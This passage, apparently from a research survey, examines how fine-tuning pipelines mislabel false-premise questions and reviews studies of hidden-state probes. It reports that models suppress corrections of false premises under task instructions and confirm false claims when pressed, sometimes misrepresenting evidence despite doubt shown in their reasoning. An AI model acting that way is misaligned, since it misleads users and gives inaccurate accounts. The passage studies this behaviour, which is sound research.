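Two of Yang and colleagues' other methods keep more information from the ten replies, but neither solves the problem. One adds the model's confidence to the target. With "1998" as the gold answer, the guessing model might learn to say it is about 60% confident that the answer is 1998, which expresses doubt about the date but leaves the premise unchallenged. The other method turns all ten replies into training examples and replaces the incorrect ones with apologies. The guessing model would train on six copies of "1998" and four apologies, one of which replaces its only good reply.

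*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a score. It compares several of the model's replies with the gold answer and trains more strongly on questions where the model shows more knowledge. When the model shows too little knowledge, it also encourages the model to produce a special "I don't know" marker. If the score is the fraction of correct replies, "1998" would get 0.6 and "2004" would get 0.3. Training would still reinforce each error, though less strongly than if the model had always given that date.

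Labels also depend on the grader. In that paper's comparison of grading methods, exact matching was 63% and 71% accurate in two conditions, while a language model acting as judge was more than 93% accurate in both. Exact matching therefore makes mistakes even on ordinary answers, which are easier to match than premise corrections.

#### SliCK's four categories

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, divide knowledge more finely. Their method, SliCK, uses ten prompts for each question, each beginning with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and their answers. For every prompt, they collect one greedy answer, for which the model always picks the most probable next word or word piece, and 16 answers with some randomness. They grade the resulting 170 answers per question by exact match.

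| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Random samples (160) | Share of their dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

A single correct answer out of 170 keeps a question out of SliCK's Unknown category. Suppose the gold answer is "1998" and each of the 160 random samples has a 1% chance of matching it. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one matches is about 80%. A model that almost never endorses the false premise could therefore still count as having weak knowledge of the date.

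The example questions in the prompt add to the problem. Gekhman and colleagues choose examples of the same relation, so a question about where Paris is located follows four questions about where other places are located. They do this because their model has not yet learned to follow instructions and needs examples of the answer format. For the Zuckerberg question, the examples would presumably be four questions about when people founded companies, each followed by a year. A model that continues this pattern will give a year, even if it would have rejected the premise without the examples. If the gold answer is a correction, a year alone cannot match it, and the question will probably be labeled Unknown.

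*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) still uses SliCK, but keeps only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions. (Guy Kaplan, the first author, is not the Kaplan who built CO-OP.) Dropping the two middle categories gives a cleaner separation for ordinary facts. But if the gold answer to the Zuckerberg question were "1998" and all ten greedy answers matched it, the question would be kept and labeled HighlyKnown, the category for what the model knows most securely.

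### What the labels do in training

Gekhman and colleagues developed SliCK to test whether teaching a model new facts in fine-tuning makes it worse at using the facts it already has. They created training sets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown questions. They then trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on each set, with the gold answers as targets, and tested each resulting model on other questions.

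The model learned the Unknown examples more slowly than the Known ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance on a development set peaked, the Unknown examples did little harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. Longer training was harmful: when every training example was Unknown, accuracy on the full test set fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On test questions that had been HighlyKnown before fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm also spread to types of question not in the training set.

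They then replaced the gold answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set that was half Known and half Unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% both at the early stopping point and after longer training. With the original gold answers, the model had answered every question, and its accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. Relabeling therefore seems to prevent much of the damage from longer training. However, the relabeled model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point and 55.6% after longer training, so it answered about 36% and then 34% of all test questions correctly. That is fewer correct answers than with the original labels, but it also made fewer errors.

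Kaplan and colleagues found the same kind of harm in newer models. In their main example, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy remained stable when they trained only on known facts. They report that interference is worse when new facts involve names that resemble existing ones. After they trained the model to say that the invented city "Bergadena" is in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. Random identifiers caused almost no interference, even with a million new facts.

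These studies make it plausible that bad labels on false-premise questions can affect more than the questions themselves, but don't show it. Both use EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions built from Wikidata facts, so the premises should be true wherever Wikidata is right. Gekhman and colleagues considered using made-up facts but decided against it because they might behave differently from real ones. A founding date for Zuckerberg's Google is closer to a made-up fact than to a true one that the model failed to learn. Kaplan and colleagues' result gives some reason to worry about false-premise questions that combine famous names, since these overlap heavily with facts the model already has. Nobody seems to have tested for that effect directly.

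Filtering can also miss false-premise questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing Unknown examples reduced the damage without lowering performance. This filter would remove the Zuckerberg question if it were labeled Unknown. But if the gold answer is "1998" and the model often guesses that date, the question is labeled Known and stays in the training set.

### Agreement without a gold answer

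Some pipelines avoid gold answers when sorting questions and look at how much a model's replies vary. The idea is that a model which has learned an answer will keep giving it, while a model that is guessing will give different answers. Zhang and colleagues test this approach in a second version of R-Tuning. They ask each question ten times and measure the spread of the answers with entropy:

*u* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

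Here *p* is the fraction of replies that give a particular answer, and the sum is over all the different answers. Entropy is zero if all ten replies agree and highest if all ten differ, when it equals ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms).

The guessing model's fractions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

*u* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

If the pipeline counts anything below 1.0 as known, it labels the Zuckerberg question as known. No gold answer is available, so the obvious training target is the most common reply, "1998".

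The cut-off of 1.0 is invented. Zhang and colleagues instead rank all the questions by entropy and treat the most uncertain half as unknown, so a question's label depends on the rest of the pool. They report that the entropy of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to ParaRel, a set of factual questions, averaged 0.43 to 0.48 on questions their own models had answered correctly and 0.69 to 0.74 on those their models had answered incorrectly. In a similar pool, a score of 0.90 would probably fall in the uncertain half. The same ten replies could therefore get the question labeled unknown in an easy pool and known in a hard one. R-Tuning also still needs a reference answer when it ranks by entropy, because Zhang and colleagues add the gold answer to the training target in both halves.

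A simpler measure is the share of replies that give the most common answer, which is 60% for the guessing model. A pipeline that requires a majority would label the question known, but one that requires 70% agreement would label it unknown.

Neither measure takes account of what the replies mean. If six replies had corrected the premise, three had said "2004" and one had said "1998", the entropy would still be 0.90 and the largest share would still be 0.6. Low entropy shows that the model replies consistently, but not whether it is correcting the premise or endorsing it.

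### When the model already corrects the premise

The labels can do more harm to a model that behaves well. Suppose that a different model, the correcting model, rejects the premise in all ten replies, using different words each time and never mentioning a date. If the gold answer is "1998", none of its replies counts as correct. Yang and colleagues' rule labels the question unknown, and the model trains on an apology. Under R-Tuning's main method, it would train on "1998" followed by "I am unsure". Both methods treat a bad gold answer as a gap in the model's knowledge and train the model away from rejecting the premise.

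The table compares the two invented models under several rules. "Graded by meaning" assumes a grader that recognizes any adequate correction.

| Rule | Guessing model: label and target | Correcting model: label and target |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 correct; gold answer "1998" | Known; "1998" | Unknown; "I don't know" |
| At least 1 in 10 correct; correction matched word for word | Unknown; "I don't know" | Unknown; "I don't know" |
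| At least 1 in 10 correct; correction graded by meaning | Known; a correction | Known; a correction |
| Entropy below 1.0; replies grouped by meaning | Known; "1998" | Known; a correction |
| Entropy below 1.0; replies grouped by exact wording | Known; "1998" | Unknown; "I don't know" |

Only the rule that checks whether replies match a correction in meaning produces a good target for both models. Grouping replies by meaning helps the correcting model, because its ten rejections count as one answer, with zero entropy. Grouping them by exact wording gives the maximum entropy of 2.30, so the pipeline treats ten versions of the same correct reply as ten different guesses.

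The refusal detector in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* compares the meaning of a reply with a list of phrases, including "It is impossible to know" and "There is no right answer", and counts the reply as a refusal if the similarity reaches 0.75. The list has no phrases that reject a premise, so a reply that Zuckerberg did not start Google might fall below the threshold and count as an attempted answer, which the pipeline would grade as wrong. If the reply reaches the threshold, the pipeline records a refusal but does not record that the model corrected the question.

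### Forcing a short answer

To find out whether a model that declined a question could have answered it correctly, developers can ask again and require an answer. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, do this in two passes. In the first pass, the model can give a short answer or return "UNANSWERED". In the second, they repeat only the questions it refused, instruct it always to answer, and give it ten examples of questions with direct answers. If the model still does not answer, they count the reply as incorrect.

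Pan and colleagues' Refusal Index measures how well a model's refusals track its ignorance. It is the rank correlation between the model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting the question wrong, so a high value means that the model tends to refuse the questions it would get wrong. Pan and colleagues use the index for evaluation and do not create training labels from it. But a developer could easily create labels from the second pass by marking a refused question as known if the forced answer is correct.

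Suppose the correcting model returns "UNANSWERED" to the Zuckerberg question because the prompt leaves little room for an explanation. In the second pass, it has to answer and gives "1998". If that is the gold answer, the model appears to have refused a question it could answer, so a sound refusal is counted as excessive caution. If the gold answer is a correction, "1998" is marked wrong and the refusal appears justified, but the result suggests that the model lacked knowledge. If the model instead ignores the instruction and corrects the premise, its reply will usually be marked wrong when the gold answer is "1998".

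The grading instructions create a further difficulty because they let an answer omit information implied by the question. For "What city is OpenAI in?", "San Francisco" is enough even if the gold answer includes California. This is reasonable when what the question implies is true. But part of what the Zuckerberg question implies is false, and "1998" alone still gets full credit if that is the gold answer.

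Pan and colleagues mostly avoid these problems through their choice of data. Their main test uses SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with single answers that two annotators checked independently. They also recognize that some of their test questions about misleading documents have no correct answer to grade against, and they combine those questions with ordinary ones to calculate the index. Applying the same procedure to questions that nobody has checked would risk these problems.

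### How these questions enter the pool

User logs are the most obvious source of false-premise questions, because people ask about things they misunderstand. But the logs lack gold answers, so a developer has to write references, ask another model to write them, or rely on agreement between replies. If a stronger model answers the Zuckerberg question with "1998", its mistake can become the gold answer for a weaker model.

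Questions written by language models are a less obvious source of false premises. *Reverse Question Answering* gives a model an answer and asks it to write a question to which that is the only correct answer. This is an appealing way to build a dataset because every question comes with a gold answer, but that includes any question with a false premise. If a pipeline accepts the question about the death of Jonathan, the living tortoise, it will also store the answer the model started from, and checking replies against that answer will not reveal the mistake.

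The researchers sorted questions into five categories in a setting where the required answer combined a number with text, such as "120 counties". Successful questions were mostly answerable. Nearly 60% of GPT-4's failed questions, those that the required answer did not fit, were unanswerable. That figure includes every kind of unanswerable question they considered, so it is not an estimate of the false-premise rate. False premises and missing information were the most common problems. The prompt allowed models to reply "IDK" if no suitable question existed, but they did so less than 1% of the time.

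Checking the questions can remove many of these errors. The researchers had GPT-4o judge whether the given answer fitted each question, and its judgments agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time. They also asked models to answer their own questions. Claude 3 Opus answered its invalid question correctly in 33% of cases involving plain numbers, which exposed the mistake. Agreement between the two answers would be less reassuring for a false premise, because a model that writes the Zuckerberg question for the answer "1998" and then answers "1998" would pass the check.

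In recent work, Kaplan and colleagues used SliCK to measure forgetting in a model fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies. They used a language model to find the examples that contained facts and write questions about those facts, then sorted the questions with SliCK. The study shows how a method developed for database facts can be applied to less controlled material, though there is no evidence that false premises distorted its results.

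#### How many examples could be affected

The number of false-premise questions in a pool depends mainly on where the questions come from. The rates below roughly match the earlier estimates for filtered search queries (at most 5%), chatbot logs (13%) and questions from a Reddit forum (25%). The last column assumes that the pipeline labels every false-premise question unknown, along with 36% of the true-premise questions, as Gekhman and colleagues' pipeline did with EntityQuestions.

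| False-premise rate | Number in 10,000 questions | Share of all "unknown" questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 13% |
| 13% | 1,300 | 29% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 48% |

For example, if 13% of 10,000 questions have a false premise, the other 8,700 have a true one. If 36% of those are labeled unknown, that makes 3,132, and adding the 1,300 false-premise questions brings the unknowns to 4,432. About 29% of the examples that teach the model to say "I don't know" would then be questions that called for a correction.

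These figures show how many questions are exposed to mislabeling, but the number with bad training targets could be much lower. Some questions would get a correction as their target, especially with good references and a grader that compares meanings. Others would be labeled "known" and train the model to endorse an error. The split between the two kinds of mistake would depend on the pipeline, so a mislabeling rate cannot be calculated from a base rate alone.

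Curated trivia should suffer much less from this problem, because its writers usually start from an established fact and check that the question leads to it. For *Reverse Question Answering*, the researchers took expert-written trivia, had a PhD student check every question and answer, and edited the unanswerable questions. Yang and colleagues drew their 8,000 training questions from TriviaQA, another trivia dataset, so the problem probably had little effect on their main results. The same pipeline would be much riskier with chatbot logs, where the premises are unchecked and the reference answers may come from another model.

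## Models that know the premise is false and answer anyway

The guessing model in the invented example answered "No" whenever the developer asked whether Zuckerberg started Google, but it usually gave a date when the question assumed he did. Researchers have found real models that behave this way, though how often depends heavily on the wording of the request and on how the researchers decide what a model knows.

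### Three causes of the same bad answer

A model that answers "1998" when asked what year Mark Zuckerberg founded Google may never have learned who founded the company. It may have learned this but fail to apply it when the question is about a date. Or it may correct the premise when asked the question alone, but leave out the correction when given instructions that discourage it, such as "just the year, no explanation".

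| Cause | Bare false-premise question | Same question inside a task | Premise question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | A date | A date | "Yes", or a guess |
| The model has the fact but does not apply it | A date | A date | "No" |
| The task discourages correction | A correction | A date | "No" |

All three causes can produce the same date, so a developer cannot identify the cause from a label based only on this reply. A premise label, which records whether the model answers the premise question correctly, identifies the model that lacks the fact. To separate the other two causes, the developer also has to compare the model's reply to the question on its own with its reply to the same question inside a task.

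The difference matters for honesty data because "I don't know" is accurate only if the model lacks the fact. The labeling procedure can also cause the failure. The short-answer formats of SliCK and of Pan and colleagues' second pass discourage the model from correcting the premise, and a pipeline that uses them may then record the missing correction as ignorance.

### Early evidence: tigers' eggs and film dates

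The best-known evidence is a pilot test that Hu and colleagues ran before their training experiments on FalseQA. They put false-premise questions to four models of about 175 billion parameters (Bloom, OPT, Jurassic-1 and GPT-3) and to MACAW, a smaller question-answering model. When asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, Bloom answered that they are smaller, Jurassic-1 that they are the same size, and OPT and GPT-3 that they are bigger. When asked "Do tigers lay eggs?", all four large models answered that they do not.

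Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge but did not activate it. The pilot supports this less consistently than their summary suggests. MACAW said tigers do lay eggs, so it may have lacked the fact. Bloom, OPT and Jurassic-1 all said Thomas Edison had developed software. Across the pilot, five models answered five false-premise questions and accepted the premise all 25 times. They answered the direct questions acceptably 21 times, if any nineteenth-century date counts as correct for the invention of tennis.

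Some of the direct questions also did not ask about the premise itself. To test the premise that someone launched a tennis match in the 1200s, the researchers asked when tennis was invented, and three models answered 1874. That date fits the modern game, but people played an older form of tennis in medieval France, so a model could have learned about both without contradiction. Hu and colleagues concede that it is hard to probe what models know, and they did not investigate whether missing knowledge explained some failures. They also note that ChatGPT, then new, handled such questions satisfactorily. The pilot is therefore a small case study of models from 2022, useful mainly for showing that the mismatch can occur.

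Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, tested the mismatch on a much larger scale. They report that Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, scored 100% on direct questions and 24.3% on 4,004 matching false-premise questions. The first score was 100% by design, because they asked the model about facts from Wikidata and kept a fact only if the correct value appeared in its answer. They then replaced that value with a false one to make the false-premise questions.

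The 24.3% figure combines results from 4,004 questions, which cover 1,001 films, each with a false release year and four wordings. Accuracy varied greatly between the wordings.

| Wording, with a film title and a false year filled in | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-13b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the film … released in …? | 78.9% | 52.1% |
| What was the film … released in … describing about? | 41.5% | 42.1% |
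| What was the … film … about? | 41.7% | 2.3% |
| Who are the main characters in the … film …? | 24.1% | 0.8% |

Yuan and colleagues count a reply as correct only if it contains the true year. Suppose a user asks for the main characters in "the 1995 film Titanic", which came out in 1997. A reply that names Jack and Rose is right about the film but counts as a hallucination, and so does "Titanic did not come out in 1995." The very low scores on the last two wordings may therefore partly reflect how rarely the model mentions a date unless asked. The first wording is a fairer test because the question is about the year. The larger model still failed to give the true year on this wording for nearly half of the films whose dates it had recalled. On a second set of questions, about why people won prizes that they had not won as stated, the larger model averaged 4.8%.

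### Attention heads that interfere with recall

Yuan and colleagues also looked inside the models for a cause. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. To find heads that interfered with recall, they followed each false-premise question with a fill-in-the-blank sentence that called for the true value. They then ran the model three times:

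1. They ran the original question and stored every head's activations, the numbers it passes on.
2. They replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and stored the activations again.
3. They ran the original question once more, but gave one head its activations from the placeholder run and held all the others at their original values.

If the third run raised the model's score for the true value, the chosen head had been passing on interference from the false detail. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the layers, had much larger effects than the rest. In the examples the researchers inspected, these heads attended to nearby words and did not capture the connection between the false detail and the subject of the question.

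Switching off 15 of these heads (about 1% of the heads in the 13B model) at the position of the false detail raised accuracy on the film questions from 24.3% to 59.0%. Accuracy was 23.9% when random heads were switched off instead. In the 7B model, switching off heads identified using the prize questions improved accuracy on the film questions about as much as switching off heads identified using the film questions.

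This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge than the gap in accuracy, because switching off a head adds no facts to the model. But 41% of the replies still failed the test, so the heads explain only part of the problem. The method also requires knowing which words are false, which a system in ordinary use would not know. Yuan and colleagues tested it on two Llama-2 models, so it is unclear whether newer models have comparable heads.

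### Requests that discourage a correction

More recent models usually correct a false premise if nothing else in the request interferes. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 false premises with the help of a language model, checked each by hand, and tested eight models on them. One request was for a summary of the educational philosophy of Stanford's president, Elon Musk. When given only the request, the models corrected 80% to 99% of the premises.

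The researchers then added ordinary task instructions: background about the user, a format or length, and a hint to keep to the task, such as "without any extra explanations". They made up to ten versions of each request and counted a premise as suppressed if the model had corrected the bare request but fully endorsed the premise in at least one version. Suppression ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1. Rates were considerably lower in a separate experiment that measured how often models endorsed the premise without hedging when all these instructions were present.

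| Model | Corrected the bare request | Suppressed in at least one of up to ten versions | Endorsed the premise in the separate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

The counting rule explains much of the difference. One endorsement in ten versions is enough to count, as with a one-in-ten threshold for knowledge labels. A model that endorsed the premise in one version out of five would have about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent versions, so a suppression rate near 90% is compatible with a model that corrects the premise most of the time. The lower rates better indicate what a user would see on a single occasion, and for most of these models they are still high. With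 the bare request, the same five models endorsed 0% to 5% of the premises.

In the separate experiment, telling the model about the user's background raised endorsement by only 0.4 percentage points on average across six models. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, a mild instruction to keep to the task by 10.1, and all the components together by 32.6. More explicit instructions had larger effects. GPT-5.1 endorsed 10% of the premises with only a 50-word limit, 61% when the user also said there was no need to verify the basics, and 90% when told to state the claim as fact without caveats. That last instruction more or less forbids a correction, so the 90% figure partly measures obedience. The effect of a simple length limit is more worrying for labeling, because many pipelines impose one.

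Chen and colleagues describe the models as "knowing but not correcting". This seems right for the Musk example, but their test does not establish it for every premise. The bare items are requests that assume the false premise, not questions about whether it is true, and the grader counted a refusal or a statement that the claim could not be verified as a correction. A model asked to compare two invented software versions could pass by saying it had no record of them, even if it knew nothing that refuted the premise. Corrections of such premises were also the easiest to suppress. When the premises came inside a task, Qwen3.5-9B fully endorsed 26 of 38 about fictional versions, compared with 24 of 85 that credited someone with the wrong achievement.

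The researchers also examined 134 pairs of bare and task versions in Qwen3.5-9B. The model assigned the words of the false claim about the same probability in both versions, and its internal representations of them were nearly identical. Chen and colleagues infer that it registered the error each time. However, the same words could well produce similar measurements whether or not the model had detected the error, and the comparison does not include matching true claims. Their next experiment is more persuasive. They calculated a "correction direction" from differences between the bare and task versions and added it to the model's activations. This raised the correction rate on the 134 task versions from 0% to 58%, though the model's score on a general reasoning test fell from 78% to 61%. Adding an instruction to check facts raised the correction rate to only about 21%.

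### The same claim under increasing pressure

A study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, comes closer to comparing a premise question with a false-premise request. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turns each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five queries. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile. The first query neutrally asks the model to verify the claim, so it works as a premise question. The second expresses a tentative belief in the claim, and the third treats it as established. The fourth asks for an article that supports the claim, and the fifth, the most forceful, demands a report confirming it.

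The table gives the share of false claims that each model rejected with reasoning on, at medium effort for the two OpenAI models. The last column is calculated from the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rejected 84.0% of false claims in the neutral query and 58.8% under the demand for a report. It must therefore have stopped rejecting at least 25.2% of all false claims, or 30% of those it had rejected in the neutral query.

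| Model | Neutral query | Demand for a report | Minimum share of rejections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 29.6% | 62% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0% | 55.2% | 31% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% | 52.9% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 63.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 60.7% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 58.8% | 30% |

These figures show roughly how much each cause contributes. The models failed to reject 15% to 21% of false claims in the neutral query, and these claims are the best candidates for missing knowledge. Changing the wording lowered rejection rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 76.4% when the query treated the claim as established, and most of the remaining fall came when the query asked for a piece of writing. Unused knowledge and discouraged correction are hard to separate here, because even the milder queries often ask for supporting evidence.

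Averaged over all five queries, reasoning raised the models' overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points, and models using it still failed to reject 26% to 42% of false claims. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57%, the written reasoning expressed uncertainty before the model supported the claim anyway, and in 43% the model misrepresented facts or left out evidence against the claim. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model arrived at its answer, but missing knowledge alone does not easily explain these cases.

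The study used a language model to write most of the queries and to grade the replies. On about 400 replies that people had also graded, the grader scored 0.93 on F1, a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels. Errors of that size could shift the figures by a few points but could not explain losses of 16 to 49 points.

### Knowledge and certainty on ordinary questions

Models can also fail to use what they know when a question has no false premise. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia and search queries. They treated a model as knowing an answer if it gave the gold answer in all six attempts at the plain question, one greedy and five sampled. They then asked the same questions with a different introduction. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered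 "Arctic fox" when the question followed an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

The models answered 4% to 14% of the known questions wrongly, depending on the model, dataset and introduction. Even harmless changes of wording cause some errors, so a few failures on false-premise questions would not show that the premise caused them. The losses in the 2026 studies are mostly much larger than this baseline, although they come from different models and tasks.

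Simhi and colleagues also measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first word or word piece of the answer. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were made with high certainty. They chose the threshold for high certainty that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which should have kept this percentage down. A model that confidently answers "1998" to the Zuckerberg question may therefore still know who founded Google, and its confidence does not indicate which of the three causes produced the date.

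### What an answer to the premise question proves

One might object that a premise question does not test what the model knew when it answered the original question. Asking the model to judge the doubtful claim directly, as in "Did Zuckerberg start Google?", may prompt it to retrieve a fact that it would not otherwise have used.

Asking about the premise directly probably helps the model recall the fact, but the model may still have known the fact without using it. The premise question does not contain its own answer, so a model that reliably gets such questions right must be using something it has learned. If it can do so only when asked directly, the fact is stored but hard to retrieve. A premise label is still useful in that case, because it shows that the model could be trained to correct the premise without being taught a new fact. The label does not show that the model considered the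 fact and ignored it when answering the original question. "Knows the premise is false" is therefore safest as a claim about what the model can do when asked.

A more serious difficulty is that a model may answer "No" without knowing that the claim is false. It can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, and it may tend to deny any claim it is asked to verify. Sathyanathan and colleagues' results suggest that models do have this tendency to deny. In the neutral query, GPT-OSS 20B rejected 78.8% of false claims but confirmed only 63.8% of true ones. It rejected or stayed neutral on the other 36%, so some of its correct rejections probably came from general skepticism. When the query demanded a report, it supported 81.2% of the true claims, which indicates that the demand made it more agreeable whether the claim was true or not.

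Asking the same premise question repeatedly does not solve this, because a model that always says "No" will say it six times out of six. A stronger test needs questions on which skepticism, guessing and knowledge lead to different answers. For the Zuckerberg question, such a test might look like this.

| Question | Correct answer | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Did Zuckerberg start Google? | No | A false belief that he did |
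| Did Larry Page and Sergey Brin start Google? | Yes | A habit of answering "No" |
| Who started Google? | Page and Brin | Reliance on the names in the question |
| At which university did Google's founders meet? | Stanford | A stored phrase that the model cannot use elsewhere |

The developer should ask each question in several wordings, using a separate conversation each time so that earlier answers do not influence later ones. A model that guesses at random would pass both yes-or-no questions one time in four. Its chance of passing both in each of six independent attempts would be 1 in 4,096.

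In their selection step, Yuan and colleagues already use an open question, asking for a film's release year without suggesting one. This works well for release years because a film first released in 1997 cannot also have been first released in 1995. It works less well for premises about abilities or existence. No single open question corresponds to "Do tigers lay eggs?", although "How do tigers reproduce?" comes close.

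A strict test will label some facts unknown even though the model knows them. This may matter little for ordinary facts, because Simhi and colleagues found that models gave between one and five correct answers on only 3% to 5% of questions. They also checked their labels by adjusting the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on questions labeled known, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions labeled unknown. The difference suggests that the labels reflect a real difference in what the models know. But the check is limited, because most errors on known questions remained and the adjustment produced correct answers to a few questions labeled unknown. An intervention that restores a correct answer is good evidence that the model had the fact, but a failed intervention is little evidence either way.

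None of these studies applied all of these checks to the same set of false premises. Their results show that missing knowledge cannot explain most of the failures they recorded in recent models, but they do not give a reliable estimate of the share of failures due to each cause. A developer who needs that breakdown for a particular model would have to test its knowledge of each premise separately.

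## What confidence, self-report and hidden states reveal

A developer can test a model's knowledge of a premise only after noticing that the premise needs testing. With thousands of unchecked questions, the developer needs a signal that identifies those with false premises. It is hard to separate these from sound questions that the model can't answer.

### Four candidate signals

**Answer-confidence** is how probable the model's own output makes the answer it gives. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or word piece) as it writes, and developers usually average the logarithms of those probabilities over the *n* tokens of the answer:

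confidence = (1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(token).

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) defined two measures that rely on the model's judgment of itself. For **P(True)**, the model proposes an answer. The developer then shows it the question and that answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of "True". **P(IK)**, where IK stands for "I know", is the probability the model gives that it can answer the question correctly, without reference to any particular answer.

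Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on the model to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times marked "I know" and 10 times marked "I don't know". Their largest model could separate the questions it usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a story-completion task outside its training data, the same predictor reached only 0.606. Wagner uses a version that needs no extra training, asking the model whether it can answer the question and taking the probability of "yes" as the score.

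P(IK) and P(True) both concern whether an answer is correct, so they fit the Zuckerberg question poorly. P(IK) is trained using gold answers, so a mistaken gold answer such as "1998" would introduce an error into its training. For P(True), the model would judge the answer "1998", and it could reasonably rate that answer true if it considered only Google's founding date.

The fourth signal, a **hidden-state probe**, ignores what the model writes. The developer records the model's activations, usually at the end of the prompt, for a few hundred questions labeled answerable or unanswerable. A small classifier then learns a weight for each activation and computes

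score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. A simpler version skips the learning and sets *w* to the difference between the two groups' average activations. Either way, the developer needs labeled examples before the probe can label anything.

### Probes for missing information

The idea that a model's hidden states can show that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it comes from Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They gave three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters a passage and a question, and trained probes on 800 examples from each of three datasets. Every probe had an F1 score above 75 out of 100. In one comparison, Flan-UL2 scored 13.8 for declining unanswerable questions, while a probe of its last layer scored 87.3.

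Prompting, like probing, could bring out this information. When the prompt mentioned that the question might be unanswerable, Flan-UL2's own score rose from 13.8 to 83.9. The model also appears to use the information the probe reads, since erasing it from the activations lowered the model's score on another of the datasets from 50.1 to 31.2.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, computed differences between average activations at various layers and positions. They added each difference to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the chance of the reply "unanswerable". Pushing activations strongly in that direction made their two models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction therefore controls whether a model declines without making it more selective.

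In both studies, "unanswerable" means that the passage lacks the answer. One example pairs a question about when the NBA added the three-point line with a paragraph about a soccer league. The question's premise is true, since the NBA did add the line, so a probe trained on such items may not have learned anything about false premises.

Lavi and colleagues tested their directions on other datasets. F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware, which includes subjective and philosophical questions with no settled answer, but only 59 to 62 on CREPE, the Reddit questions with false presuppositions. Both results required resetting the decision threshold with examples from the new dataset. Without that step, F1 on CREPE was 36 to 46, so a developer with no labeled false-premise questions could not rely on such a probe.

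### Too hard or wrongly asked

Wagner's study comes closest to the labeler's problem. It tests five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, usually with 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions per model, and sorts the questions into three groups:

- correct-answerable, where the question has an answer and the model gives it
- wrong-answerable, where the question has an answer and the model gets it wrong
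- unanswerable, where the question has no settled answer

Wagner trained small classifiers of the same type on either answer confidence or the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The measures of answer confidence were the average log-probability of the answer and the entropy of its first token. With each type of input, classifiers predicted whether an answerable question would get a correct answer and whether a question was answerable. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of input and prediction task.

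| What predicts what | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence predicts correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence predicts answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
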